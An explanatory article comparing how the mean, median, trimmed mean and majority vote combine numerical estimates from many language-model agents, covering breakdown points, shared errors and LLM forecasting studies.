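# Combining numerical estimates from many language-model agents: how robust are the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the vote?

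## Four ways to turn many estimates into one

Developers often ask many language models, or one model many times, for a number such as the probability of an event, the size of a market or the quality of an essay on a ten-point scale. They then combine the answers into a single figure, usually with the mean, the median, the trimmed mean or the majority vote. All four rules are far older than language models, and statisticians have long known how each behaves when a few inputs are wildly wrong. Much of that theory assumes that the errors in the inputs are independent, which is doubtful when the inputs come from copies of the same model.

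An agent is one instance of a language model, with its prompt and tools, that returns a number, called its report. An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on, and several agents may share one. The aggregate is the number a rule computes from all the reports.

People use such panels both to estimate and to grade. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) has many agents fill in the probability tables of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that records how likely each variable's values are, given the variables that influence it. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) collects repeated estimates from models such as GPT-5 on economic quantities and on Fermi problems, which call for a rough figure from little data. In *DLawBench* (2026), which tests how well language models conduct legal consultations, three other models score the work. *AGORA*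 (2026) compares ways of combining scores from five models.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different number each time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) treats a single score as one noisy draw from the scores a judge might give, and averages eight. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a model judge under identical conditions, and 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed, although the overall score moved by only about a point. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) scored one image 5,000 times and found that the spread of the average score shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of runs, with little left to gain after about 50.

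Averaging reduces ordinary scatter, but a single wild answer can badly distort the mean. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* discards the top and bottom tenth of its agents' estimates because a model occasionally hallucinates (makes something up) or returns a figure far from the others.

### The rules and what they minimise

Suppose nine agents estimate the same quantity and report 41, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55 and 58.

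The mean is the sum of the reports divided by their number, here 447/9, or 49.7. The median is the middle report when they are sorted, here 50. With an even number of reports, it is usually the average of the middle two. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest reports and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes 41 and 58, and the other seven average 49.7. A vote picks the most common answer. It is useless here because all nine numbers differ and each gets one vote. A vote needs a question with few possible answers, such as whether the quantity exceeds 60.

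Each rule solves a minimisation problem that explains most of the rule's behaviour. The problem is to find the value with the smallest sum of distances from the reports, after raising each distance to some power q. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, note that this value is the mean when q is 2 and the median when q is 1. For the nine reports, the squared distances add up to 238 from the mean and 239 from the median, while the unsquared distances add up to 39.3 from the mean and 39 from the median.

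The median minimises the sum of the distances to the reports. Moving a candidate value up by a small step takes it further from every report below it and closer to every report above it, by the same amount each time. The sum therefore stops falling once equal numbers of reports lie on either side, however far away they are. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances. A report's pull on the candidate then grows with its distance, and the mean is the point where the pulls balance. The trimmed mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the reports left after the trim. The vote minimises the number of agents whose answer differs from the aggregate.

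With an odd number of agents, the median and the majority vote give the same answer to a yes/no question. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0 and sort the reports, the middle entry is 1 exactly when more than half of the agents answered yes. The mean of the same reports is the share of yes answers. Similarly, the median of numerical estimates exceeds a threshold exactly when a majority of the estimates exceed it. Five of the nine reports lie above 49 and only four lie above 50, so a series of majority votes on thresholds would converge on 50.

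*DLawBench* chose the median for its three judges because, if they score 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, in line with the majority, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. This is partly a matter of taste, since the mean also reflects the third judge's dissent and the median does not. Across 168,383 three-judge scores, switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the scores on two of the criteria by over 0.05. This comparison has no correct score to check against, so it doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

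The median also requires only that the estimates can be ranked, as Dietrich and List point out. It therefore works on grades such as A, B and C, and it gives the same answer on a linear and a logarithmic scale, which matters for Fermi problems, where agents can differ by factors of ten. Reports of 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 have a median of 10,000 on either scale, but their mean is 337,000 on the linear scale and about 21,500 if you average their logarithms and convert back.

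The mean has an advantage over the median when the numbers being estimated are linked, as probabilities that must add up to 1 are. Suppose three agents divide probability among three outcomes, and each gives 0.8 to a different outcome and 0.1 to the other two. The median for every outcome is 0.1, so the medians add up to only 0.3, while the means are a third each and add up to 1. Trimmed means can also fail to add up to 1, which is one reason why *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* rescales its probabilities after trimming. The mean does not preserve every kind of link, however. Dietrich and List give an example in which experts estimate productivity, employment and their product, GDP, and the combined GDP figure does not equal combined productivity times combined employment, whether the estimates are combined by median or by mean. Reports that consist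 of several numbers can also be treated as points in space and combined with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports.

### How many bad reports it takes

The table shows how errors in some reports affect the four rules, using altered versions of the nine reports. The vote is on whether the quantity exceeds 60.

| Change to the nine reports | Mean | Trimmed mean, one off each end | Median | Votes for "above 60" |
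|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 49.7 | 50 | 0 of 9 |
| 58 becomes 1000 | 154.3 | 49.7 | 50 | 1 of 9 |
| 55 and 58 become 1000 | 259.3 | 184.7 | 50 | 2 of 9 |
| 41, 44, 46 and 48 become 1000 | 474.2 | 459.7 | 58 | 4 of 9 |
| 41, 44, 46, 48 and 50 become 1000 | 579.8 | 595.1 | 1000 | 5 of 9 |
| Every report rises by 15 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 65 | 7 of 9 |

One bad report badly distorts the mean. Trimming one report from each end removes a single report of 1000, but a second one stays in the average. It takes five such reports to badly distort the median.

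The breakdown point measures this as the smallest share of reports that someone would have to replace to push the aggregate arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point*, by Davies and Gather, traces the idea to the statistician Frank Hampel around 1970 and the simple version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. For N reports, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/N. A trimmed mean that drops k reports from each end has a breakdown point of (k + 1)/N (*Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*). With nine reports, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean, 2/9 for the trimmed mean in the table and 5/9 for the median.

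Published values can differ by one report because authors count in two ways. *Breakdown and Groups* uses the smallest share of reports that breaks the rule, as above. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, use the largest share that the rule withstands, which is 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median of nine reports. As the panel grows, both counts approach 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

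It helps to work out how many estimates a trim will drop before choosing it. *AGORA* includes a baseline that drops a fifth of the scores at each end. With five judges, that removes only the highest and lowest scores, so two bad judges who err in the same direction are enough to break it. A ten percent trim on nine agents drops no estimates at all, because 0.9 rounds down to zero.

No rule can withstand half the reports being bad if it has the natural property that adding a constant to every report adds the same constant to the aggregate. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves this. For example, suppose five of ten reports are near 50 and the other five are near 1,000,050. If the high ones are bad, the aggregate must stay near 50. If the low ones are bad, the same property requires it to stay near 1,000,050. The reports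 are identical in both cases, so no rule can do both.

If fewer than half the reports are bad, the median lies within the honest range, which is the interval from the lowest to the highest report of the uncompromised agents. This is a stronger guarantee than staying finite. With an odd number of reports, N = 2k + 1, at most k are bad. The median and the reports ranked above it number k + 1, so at least one of them is honest, and the median cannot exceed the highest honest report. The median and the reports ranked below it also number k + 1, so the median cannot fall below the lowest honest report. For even N, the same argument applies to each of the two middle reports, and therefore to their average. A trimmed mean has the same guarantee as long as the number of bad reports does not exceed the number it drops from each end.

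In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) tested the guarantee on simulated robot arms. The controller re-plans as the arm moves, so at any moment seven or eight overlapping plans each contain a proposal for the next movement. Jiang corrupted the observations behind some of these plans. In 53,704 time steps with fewer than half the proposals corrupt, the median always stayed within the range of the clean proposals, while the mean fell outside it in 81 to 93 percent of those steps. With exactly half corrupt, the median also fell outside the range in 71 to 84 percent of cases.

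The median can still move a long way within the honest range, though. When the four lowest of the nine reports become 1000, the median rises from 50 to 58, the highest value an honest agent reported. Jiang also simulated an attacker who pushed the median as far as the honest range allowed. On one task, the arm still succeeded 83.5 percent of the time when the attacker chose the direction separately at each step, but only 65 percent when the attacker kept pushing in the same direction.

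All of this assumes an unbounded scale. Probabilities and quality scores are bounded, so one bad report can move the mean by at most the width of the scale divided by N. With nine agents and a scale from 0 to 100, that limit is 11.1 points, and changing one report from 58 to 100 moves the mean only from 49.7 to 54.3. The mean is then much less fragile than its breakdown point suggests, and the median can move more than the mean does. Suppose four agents put a probability at 0.1 and five put it at 0.9. If one of the five switches to 0.1, the median falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the mean falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. Both medians lie within the honest range, but that is little help to someone who has to act on the forecast.

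### What the median costs

The median resists extreme estimates better than the mean, but it is less precise when errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In a large panel, its variance, or average squared distance from the centre, is then about π/2 (1.57) times that of the mean, so the median of 157 reports is about as precise as the mean of 100. For nine agents the factor is about 1.5.

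The comparison changes quickly once some reports come from a wider distribution. According to the survey *Robust Estimation*, ten percent contamination lowers the efficiency of the mean to about 70 percent, and the mean is then no longer more efficient than the median. A mean with 6 percent trimmed stayed above roughly 95 percent efficiency at every level of contamination the survey considers. Light trimming therefore looks like the better choice for a panel whose only problem is an occasional error. The median is worth its lower efficiency when close to half of the reports might be bad.

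People have disagreed about the two rules for more than a century. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) examined the entries in a competition at a Plymouth cattle show, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The median of the 787 usable guesses was 1207 lb, which was 9 lb, or 0.8 percent, above the true weight of 1198 lb.

All of those figures are slightly wrong, though they still circulate, and Dietrich and List repeat them. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's working papers and found that the median guess was 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb, so the median was off by 11 lb. The mean guess was 1197 lb, the same as the ox's weight. So the mean did better than the median in the median's best-known success, and trimming would only have moved the estimate away from the true weight. The low guesses spread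 out further than the high ones, which pulled the mean below the median, in this case toward the true weight. We can't tell from one competition which rule is more accurate in general.

Galton based his case for the median on voting rather than accuracy. He thought of the aggregate as the outcome of a vote in which a majority would reject any figure other than the middlemost as too high or too low. Of the nine agents, for instance, five would reject 52 as too high because they reported less. Karl Pearson, in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of his *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, quotes Galton's complaint that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". When a correspondent asked about the mean, Galton (1907) added, in a letter headed *The Ballot-Box*, that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place. Without the 58, the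 median of the remaining eight reports is 49. He recommended the median to juries that fix damages and councils that vote money, whose members may well want the figure to come out high or low.

Galton considered his cards excellent material because the sixpenny fee discouraged practical jokes, the prizes gave everyone a motive to guess well, and no orator had swayed the crowd. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a panel of language-model agents.

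### Errors that agents share

A simple model helps to show what combining can and cannot repair:

report = truth + shared error + own error

Shared error is the part all agents have in common on a question, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated text or misread the prompt in the same way. Own error is independent of the other agents' errors and averages out to zero. When the agents share a base model, random word choice produces own error, while a gap in the training data produces shared error. In a panel with several base models, some errors will be common to only a few agents, so the split into two parts is only approximate.

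Averaging N reports divides the variance of the own errors by N and leaves the shared error whole. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

(shared error)² + (variance of own error)/N.

If agents share an error of 15 and their own errors have a variance of 25, the expected squared error is 250 for one agent, 227.8 for the mean of nine and 225.0 for the mean of a thousand. Using the median of nine instead of the mean raises 227.8 to about 229. This increase is small compared with the 225 that comes from the shared error, and so is the gain from adding agents. The effective number expresses this limit as the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. The same limit applies to the image that a model scored thousands of times, where the average of 50 runs is stable but may be consistently wrong.

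Dietrich and List prove a matching result for the median. If the members of a group judge independently, and each is less than 50% likely to overestimate and less than 50% likely to underestimate, the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows. If common causes sometimes mislead everyone, larger groups still do better than small ones, but the probability typically levels off below 1.

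In the last row of the table, the only error is one that all the agents share. Every report rises by 15, and so do the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. The vote flips from none to seven out of nine. No outlier appears, and the gap between the highest and lowest report is still 17, so a check for disagreement among the agents would not detect the error. Jiang observes that no rule whose output moves with its inputs can remove such a shift. Adding agents does not help if they share the error. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, similarly conclude that when a population of agents runs on one base model, part of the risk remains however large the population grows.

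The breakdown point seems well suited to hostile agents, whose reports someone has chosen in order to mislead, but its guarantee holds only while fewer than half the agents are hostile. That is harder to count on when the agents share a base model, because an attack that works on one may well work on all of them. Five compromised agents out of nine would be very unlikely if each had to be attacked separately, but much less surprising if the same attack works on every agent.

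An agent that isn't compromised may still misreport its estimate because it anticipates the aggregation rule. Suppose the agent that reported 58 treats 58 as the right answer and aims to get the aggregate as close to it as possible. Under the mean, it can report 133 to make the aggregate exactly 58. Under the median, reporting 133 instead of 58 changes nothing, because both values are above the median. For an agent with that aim, acting alone on a single question, the median is strategyproof, meaning that no misreport gets it a result it prefers. An agent rewarded for agreeing with the panel may instead do best to report its guess at the median rather than its own estimate.

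## Crowds of different models forecasting real events

Agents that run on different base models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, because developers train those models on partly different data and with different methods. Forecasting is a good test of how much this helps, since the correct answer to every question eventually becomes known and no model can have read the outcome in advance.

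*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that later studies build on. The test used 31 yes/no questions from a tournament held on the forecasting platform Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024, on subjects from interest rates to Indian air quality. Twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, answered each question three times, and the median of all the answers was the crowd's forecast. The paper compared this with the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants.

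The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19.

Thirty-one questions are too few to show which of the two crowds was more accurate. Judging by the spread of the scores, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.05 by which the models beat a constant forecast of 0.5. Schoenegger and colleagues found the crowds equivalent to within 0.08, but they warn that this is a wide band. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to, but that gap could also be due to chance.

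The models also leaned towards yes. Their forecasts averaged 57 percent, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45 percent) resolved yes. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. If the lean is real, it is a shared error that the median cannot remove. It would have worsened the crowd's Brier score by about 0.015, assuming the medians leaned as far as the individual forecasts. But forecasts averaging 57 percent imply about 18 yes outcomes, and 14 is not very unlikely, so 31 questions do not firmly establish the lean either.

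In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the human median and were asked to revise their forecasts. Both improved, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, because the models gave the human median the wrong weight.

### Worse than saying 0.5

Schoenegger and colleagues tested only the median. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared several rules, using 15 models and 254 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. Five models were small enough to run locally, and the other ten were cloud models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered each question once, without web search.

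These questions had already resolved, so a model might have seen the answers in its training data (contamination). Douven therefore based the main comparison on 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff. The mean of the small models scored 36 percent worse than the mean of the cloud models on the initial set of 208 questions, many of them older, but 9 percent worse on the 94 later questions. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the initial set and ninth on the later questions.

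On the clean questions, the mean of the fifteen models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median scored 0.343. Both did worse than always forecasting 0.5, as did each of the fifteen models on its own.

The questions were predictable to some degree. Market prices from September 2024, the training cutoff of three of the OpenAI models, scored 0.204 on the 208 questions, better than those models, which scored between 0.328 and 0.347. Douven also compares the mean of all the models with market prices from August 2025 and finds the market twice as accurate. That comparison is less fair to the models, because most of the questions had resolved by then and their last price was the closing price.

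The mean beat the median even though it barely separated true statements from false ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false statement, the mean gave the true one the higher probability 49.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. This result weighs against Douven's suggestion that the mean did better because averaging captures more signal.

A better explanation is that the mean stays closer to 0.5. If forecasts have nothing to do with the outcomes, and the outcomes split about evenly between yes and no, the expected Brier score is

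0.25 + average of (forecast − 0.5)²

The clean questions split 44 to 50, so this is a fair approximation. Choosing at random between 0.25 and 0.75 on every question would give the mean's score of 0.313. If the median also had no signal, its score of 0.343 corresponds to choosing between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. On this account, neither rule's forecasts had any signal, and the median's were further from 0.5.

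The mean is pulled towards the middle for a purely arithmetical reason. For any fixed number c,

(mean − c)² = average of (report − c)² − variance of the reports

Setting c to 0.5 shows that the mean is closer to 0.5 than the reports typically are, and that this difference grows as the reports disagree more. Setting c to the outcome shows that the mean's Brier score is better than the average score of its members by exactly the variance of the reports. Douven's models disagreed a lot. On the 208 questions, their individual scores average about 0.342 and the mean scored 0.266, which implies that reports on a typical question had a standard deviation of about 0.28.

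The median may not reflect that disagreement. Suppose five agents report 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95. The median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.59. If events like this happen half the time, the median's expected Brier score is 0.41 and the mean's is 0.26, where lower is better. If they happen 90 percent of the time, the median scores 0.09 and the mean 0.19. The mean has the better expected score when the true probability is below about 0.75, halfway between the two forecasts.

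The mean's advantage here therefore looks like a correction for overconfidence, and it would become a disadvantage with a crowd whose majority is usually right. A direct test would be to move the medians a fifth of the way towards 0.5 and see whether the gap closes. Douven does not report such a test, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

### Averaging in log-odds

Forecasters often average probabilities by converting each one to log-odds, taking the mean and converting back. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. This scale is attractive because equal steps in log-odds take equal amounts of evidence. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about as much evidence as going from 0.5 to 0.9, although the change in probability is much smaller.

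Douven notes that theorists have recommended this rule for agents whose judgments are independent and well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. These models were not well calibrated, and the rule did worse than both the mean and the median. The table gives Brier scores on the 94 clean questions.

| Rule | Five small models | Ten cloud models |
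|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.340 | 0.312 |
| Median | 0.354 | 0.343 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.378 | 0.360 |

Averaging in log-odds also removes the limit that a bounded scale puts on how far one report can move the mean. Suppose eight agents report 0.5 and a ninth reports 0.001. The median is 0.5 and the ordinary mean is 0.44, but the log-odds mean is 0.32. If the ninth agent instead reports one in a million, the log-odds mean drops to 0.18, while the ordinary mean barely moves. A report of exactly 0 takes the aggregate to 0 whatever the others report, so the breakdown point is again one report in nine. Language models sometimes answer 0 or 1. Capping reports at 0.01 and 0.99 limits the damage, since the ninth agent could then pull the aggregate no lower than 0.375.

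### Weights learned from past questions

The mean and the median treat all agents alike. If past questions show which agents to trust, a developer can fit weights instead. Douven used logistic regression, which multiplies each model's report by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The regression was fitted on the 160 older questions and scored 0.241 on the 94 clean ones, the best result in the study. A small neural network trained the same way scored 0.264.

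The neural network and the regression both scored better than the mean's 0.313, but only the regression beat a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. Its margin was 0.009, so always forecasting 0.5 would have achieved about seven eighths of the regression's improvement over the mean.

The pattern of wins supports the same conclusion. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its overall gain came from large wins on some of them. A constant forecast of 0.5 would also have beaten the mean on 46 questions, those where the mean was on the wrong side of 0.5. A hedged forecast should beat an overconfident forecast with no skill about half the time, and its wins should be larger than its losses.

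The models' forecasts probably contained some information that the mean did not capture. Given one true and one false statement, the regression ranked the true one higher 63 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 6 points on 94 questions. Hedging alone cannot explain this, because moving forecasts closer to 0.5 cannot improve their ranking.

Nine of the weights were negative, which may be part of the answer. When a model has a negative weight, raising its report lowers the aggregate if the other reports stay the same. A model can have a negative weight without being usually wrong. Suppose agents A and B share a bias towards yes. On one question A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.6, and on another A reports 0.6 and B reports 0.8. The mean is 0.7 both times. If A's reports are more informative, subtracting B's report from A's removes much of the shared bias and leaves 0.2 on the first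 question and −0.2 on the second. Neither the mean nor the median can cancel a shared error like this.

Douven found a formula of this kind by searching for simple expressions that mimic the neural network. The formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and puts the difference through the logistic curve. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, but its output always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so a score near 0.25 was almost guaranteed. The search also used a network trained on 48 of the 94 clean questions, so the score is not a fully independent test.

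The individual weights are doubtful, partly because fifteen weights are a lot to learn from 160 questions. This is especially true when the models' reports overlap, because shifting weight from one model to another then has little effect on the combined forecast. Many of the questions may also be contaminated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 percent of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and on 44 percent of the later ones. Weights fitted to the older questions may partly reward models for remembering outcomes, which doesn't help with new questions.

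Douven replies that contamination in the training questions can only make the fitted rules perform worse, since the test questions were clean. This is a reasonable defence of the 0.241 figure, but a weaker defence of Douven's view that the weights reflect how independent a model's errors are rather than how accurate the model is. The rank correlation between a weight's size and that independence was 0.48, which with fifteen models is just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level.

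### Pooling or picking the best model

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used far more questions, taken from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects many models' forecasts on open questions and scores them once the outcomes are known. They formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 models, and the models in each group had over a thousand forecasts in common. They set aside the strongest model in each group and tested whether any two of the others could match it. They fitted a weight for each model in a pair on half of the forecasts and scored the pair on the other half.

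In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair did at least as well as the strongest model. This test favors pairs, because the best pair is chosen using the test scores themselves, and the largest group has 136 pairs to choose from. Across all 1,121 pairs, 28 percent matched the strongest model when their forecasts were combined with fitted weights, and 6 percent when they were combined with a simple mean. A developer who picked a pair at random would usually have done better using the strongest model alone, if they knew which one it was.

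Because the fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, they adjusted the overall level of the forecast as well as each model's influence on it. In the group where Claude 3 Opus was strongest, the best pair had weights of 0.45 and 0.23. If both models give 0.9, the aggregate is 0.61, and if both give 0.1, it is 0.07. This lowers the forecast probability of yes, which helps if the models share a bias towards yes. In the five groups where pairs won most clearly, the best pair's weights always added up to less than 0.8.

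Peng and colleagues also fitted weights in log-odds, where a forecast of 0.5 becomes zero, so no weight can shift it. In the Claude 3 Opus group, only 2 of the 28 pairs matched the strongest model this way, compared with 27 when the weights were fitted on the ordinary scale. Both methods used the same models and questions, so the downward correction probably explains much of the success on the ordinary scale.

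The log-odds weights also show roughly how much a second model adds. Two well-calibrated agents with independent evidence, starting from even odds, should each get a weight of 1, for a total of 2. The totals for the best pairs ranged from 0.76 to 1.58, and were 1.1 or less in 14 of the 16 groups. Overlapping evidence and overconfidence would both lower these totals, but either way a second model added much less than independent evidence would.

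Recalibrating each weaker model by itself tested whether correction alone explained the gains. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in 7 groups but equalled the best pair in only 2, so combining two models seems to add something. The comparison still favours the pairs, because there were many more of them to choose from and the strongest model's forecasts were not recalibrated. Adding more models hardly helped, as the number of groups with a successful pool was 11 for pairs, 12 for threes, and 11 for both fours and fives.

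Pooling did worse still in a tournament on business ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had 20 models predict which of two projects would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and ranked the projects by their number of wins. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money eventually raised, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The best human investor reached 0.45.

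Csaszar and colleagues put the models' win counts on a common scale and added them up, which ranks projects in the same order as a mean. Neither the top three models combined, at about 0.69, nor all twenty combined matched the best single model. Voting and ranking methods gave similar results. The only pair that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that gain was not statistically significant. With 30 projects, a loss of 0.03 would not be significant either, so the evidence that pooling brought no large gain is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

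Both studies compare the pool with the best model, which was identified only afterwards. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 new projects, the models' performance rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of about 0.54, so the best model from one round is a reasonable but not certain choice for the next. The mean is guaranteed only to beat the average member on squared error, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which models are more accurate. A developer with good records of each model's past accuracy needs that guarantee less.

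### How Metaculus combines its bots

Metaculus now runs regular tournaments for bots, which are forecasting programs built around one or more language models, and compares the best ones with professional forecasters. For this comparison, it combines each group's forecasts into a single team forecast, using rules described in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. For a yes/no question, the team forecast is the median of the members' probabilities. For a question with several options, it is the median for each option, rescaled so that the medians sum to 1. For a numerical question, it is the average of the members' probability distributions.

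The difference makes sense because, on a numerical question, each bot submits a probability distribution over the possible values rather than a single estimate. Suppose six bots are sure that the answer lies between 10 and 20, and four are sure that it lies between 40 and 50. Averaging their forecasts gives the lower range 60 percent and the upper range 40 percent. Taking the median of the ten probabilities for each range gives the lower one 100 percent and the upper one 0, so the combined forecast would rule out a range that four of the bots are sure of. Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty would be extremely large if the answer fell in the upper range.

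Averaging distributions is also fairly robust, even though the mean of single estimates is not. If one bot out of ten gives an absurd forecast, it contributes only a tenth of the team's probability, however far off the forecast is. The team's probability for any outcome is still at least nine tenths of what it would have been without that bot. The averaged forecast is wider, however, because it includes the bots' disagreement as well as their individual uncertainty.

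On a yes/no question, the median limits the influence of a few outlying estimates, but it may discard a well-informed minority. As with Douven's models, whether the mean would do better depends on how justified the majority's confidence is.

The latest results, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are close to a tie. The team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The people who run ForecastBench came to a similar view in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Professionals still did better individually in the Metaculus tournament, where four of them finished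 ahead of every bot.

In the spring tournament, Metaculus avoided picking winners in hindsight by choosing the ten bots on their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, then comparing the teams on other questions. Selection mattered a great deal, because the median cannot help much when most of the members are mediocre. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. If every question had been yes/no, this would mean that the team typically gave the actual outcome about 11 percent less probability than the professionals did.

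Even the best bots use some of the same models. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed bot makers who responded all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. Many of these bots combine several models, but an error peculiar to GPT-5.4 could still affect most of the forecasts in a team of ten, and therefore the team's median.

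## Many runs of one model

Running one model many times is simpler than using several different models. How much the runs differ depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely next word each time, so its answer barely changes from run to run. At higher temperatures, a small early difference in wording can lead to different reasoning and a different number.

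Agents that search the web diverge further, because each search's results shape the next query. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) traces unstable forecasts to runs that miss a key piece of information, runs that rely too heavily on a wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before), and the occasional outlying opinion that arises by chance. Combining runs can remove such errors if most runs do not make them.

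### What the runs converge on

When every report comes from the same model, the truth plus the shared error is the centre of the model's answer distribution, the spread of numbers it would give over endless runs. Suppose half of those numbers lie below 80 and half above. Fewer than half lie above 85, so in a large enough sample fewer than half of the reports will too, and the median will be below 85. By the same argument, the median will be above 75. With more runs the median approaches 80, even if the truth is 62. The mean approaches the mean of the distribution, and the vote settles on the distribution's most common answer.

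*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gave 529 Fermi problems to ten small open models. It ran each model up to 30 times per problem and averaged the logarithms of the answers to find their centre. The runs on one problem typically scattered by a factor of about 6, but their centre was typically off from the truth by a factor of about 100. Error common to all of a model's runs on a problem made up 87 percent of the squared error on the logarithmic scale, so even unlimited runs could have removed only 13 percent. Averaging thirty runs cut the average error from 1.84 to 1.71 orders of magnitude.

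Some of the benchmark's reference answers are absurd (one gives a person 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors), and a wrong reference answer looks like an error that the runs share. The share was still 82 percent after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 144 most doubtful problems.

In one of their examples of a shared error, five runs of a Qwen model estimated how far the people of Australia would stretch if they joined hands. The reference answer is 45.7 million metres. Four runs gave answers between 2.5 and 4 million, and the fifth gave 25 million. All five multiplied the population by an arm span, but four then reported about a tenth of their own product. The median is 3 million, too low by a factor of 15, and the apparent outlier was the closest to the reference answer.

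The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made such slips more common and may also have kept the runs alike. On multiple-choice and mathematics questions, two models that reasoned first regardless of the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points from a vote over 30 runs, while the other eleven changed by a point or less. In tests of four models on the Fermi problems, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 widened the scatter by 30 to 70 percent but left accuracy unchanged.

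### Ten runs of the AIA Forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater built a more capable system, the AIA Forecaster. Several agents, all running on OpenAI's o3, independently research a yes/no question, and each decides what to search for. A supervisor agent then examines their disagreements, and a final formula adjusts the probability. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the complete system had a Brier score of 0.1076, statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster's 0.1110.

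Alur and colleagues also scored simple combinations of ten runs on these questions, without the supervisor or the final adjustment.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |

These scores give a rough estimate of the noise. If V is the variance of the runs on a typical question, and B is the score that unlimited runs would reach, the mean of N runs has an expected score of

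B + V/N

The drop from 0.1182 to 0.1140 is then nine tenths of V, so V is about 0.0047 and B is about 0.1135. This V corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. Run-to-run noise therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the single-run score. Only part of the rest is shared error, because even a perfect forecaster can't be certain of outcomes. On events that truly have a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster still scores 0.21 on average.

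This estimate is imprecise. In another comparison on the same questions, Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1199 without any combining, which would raise the share to between 5 and 6 percent. The discrepancy could be due to chance, since noise of this size makes the score of a single run through 498 questions vary by about 0.002.

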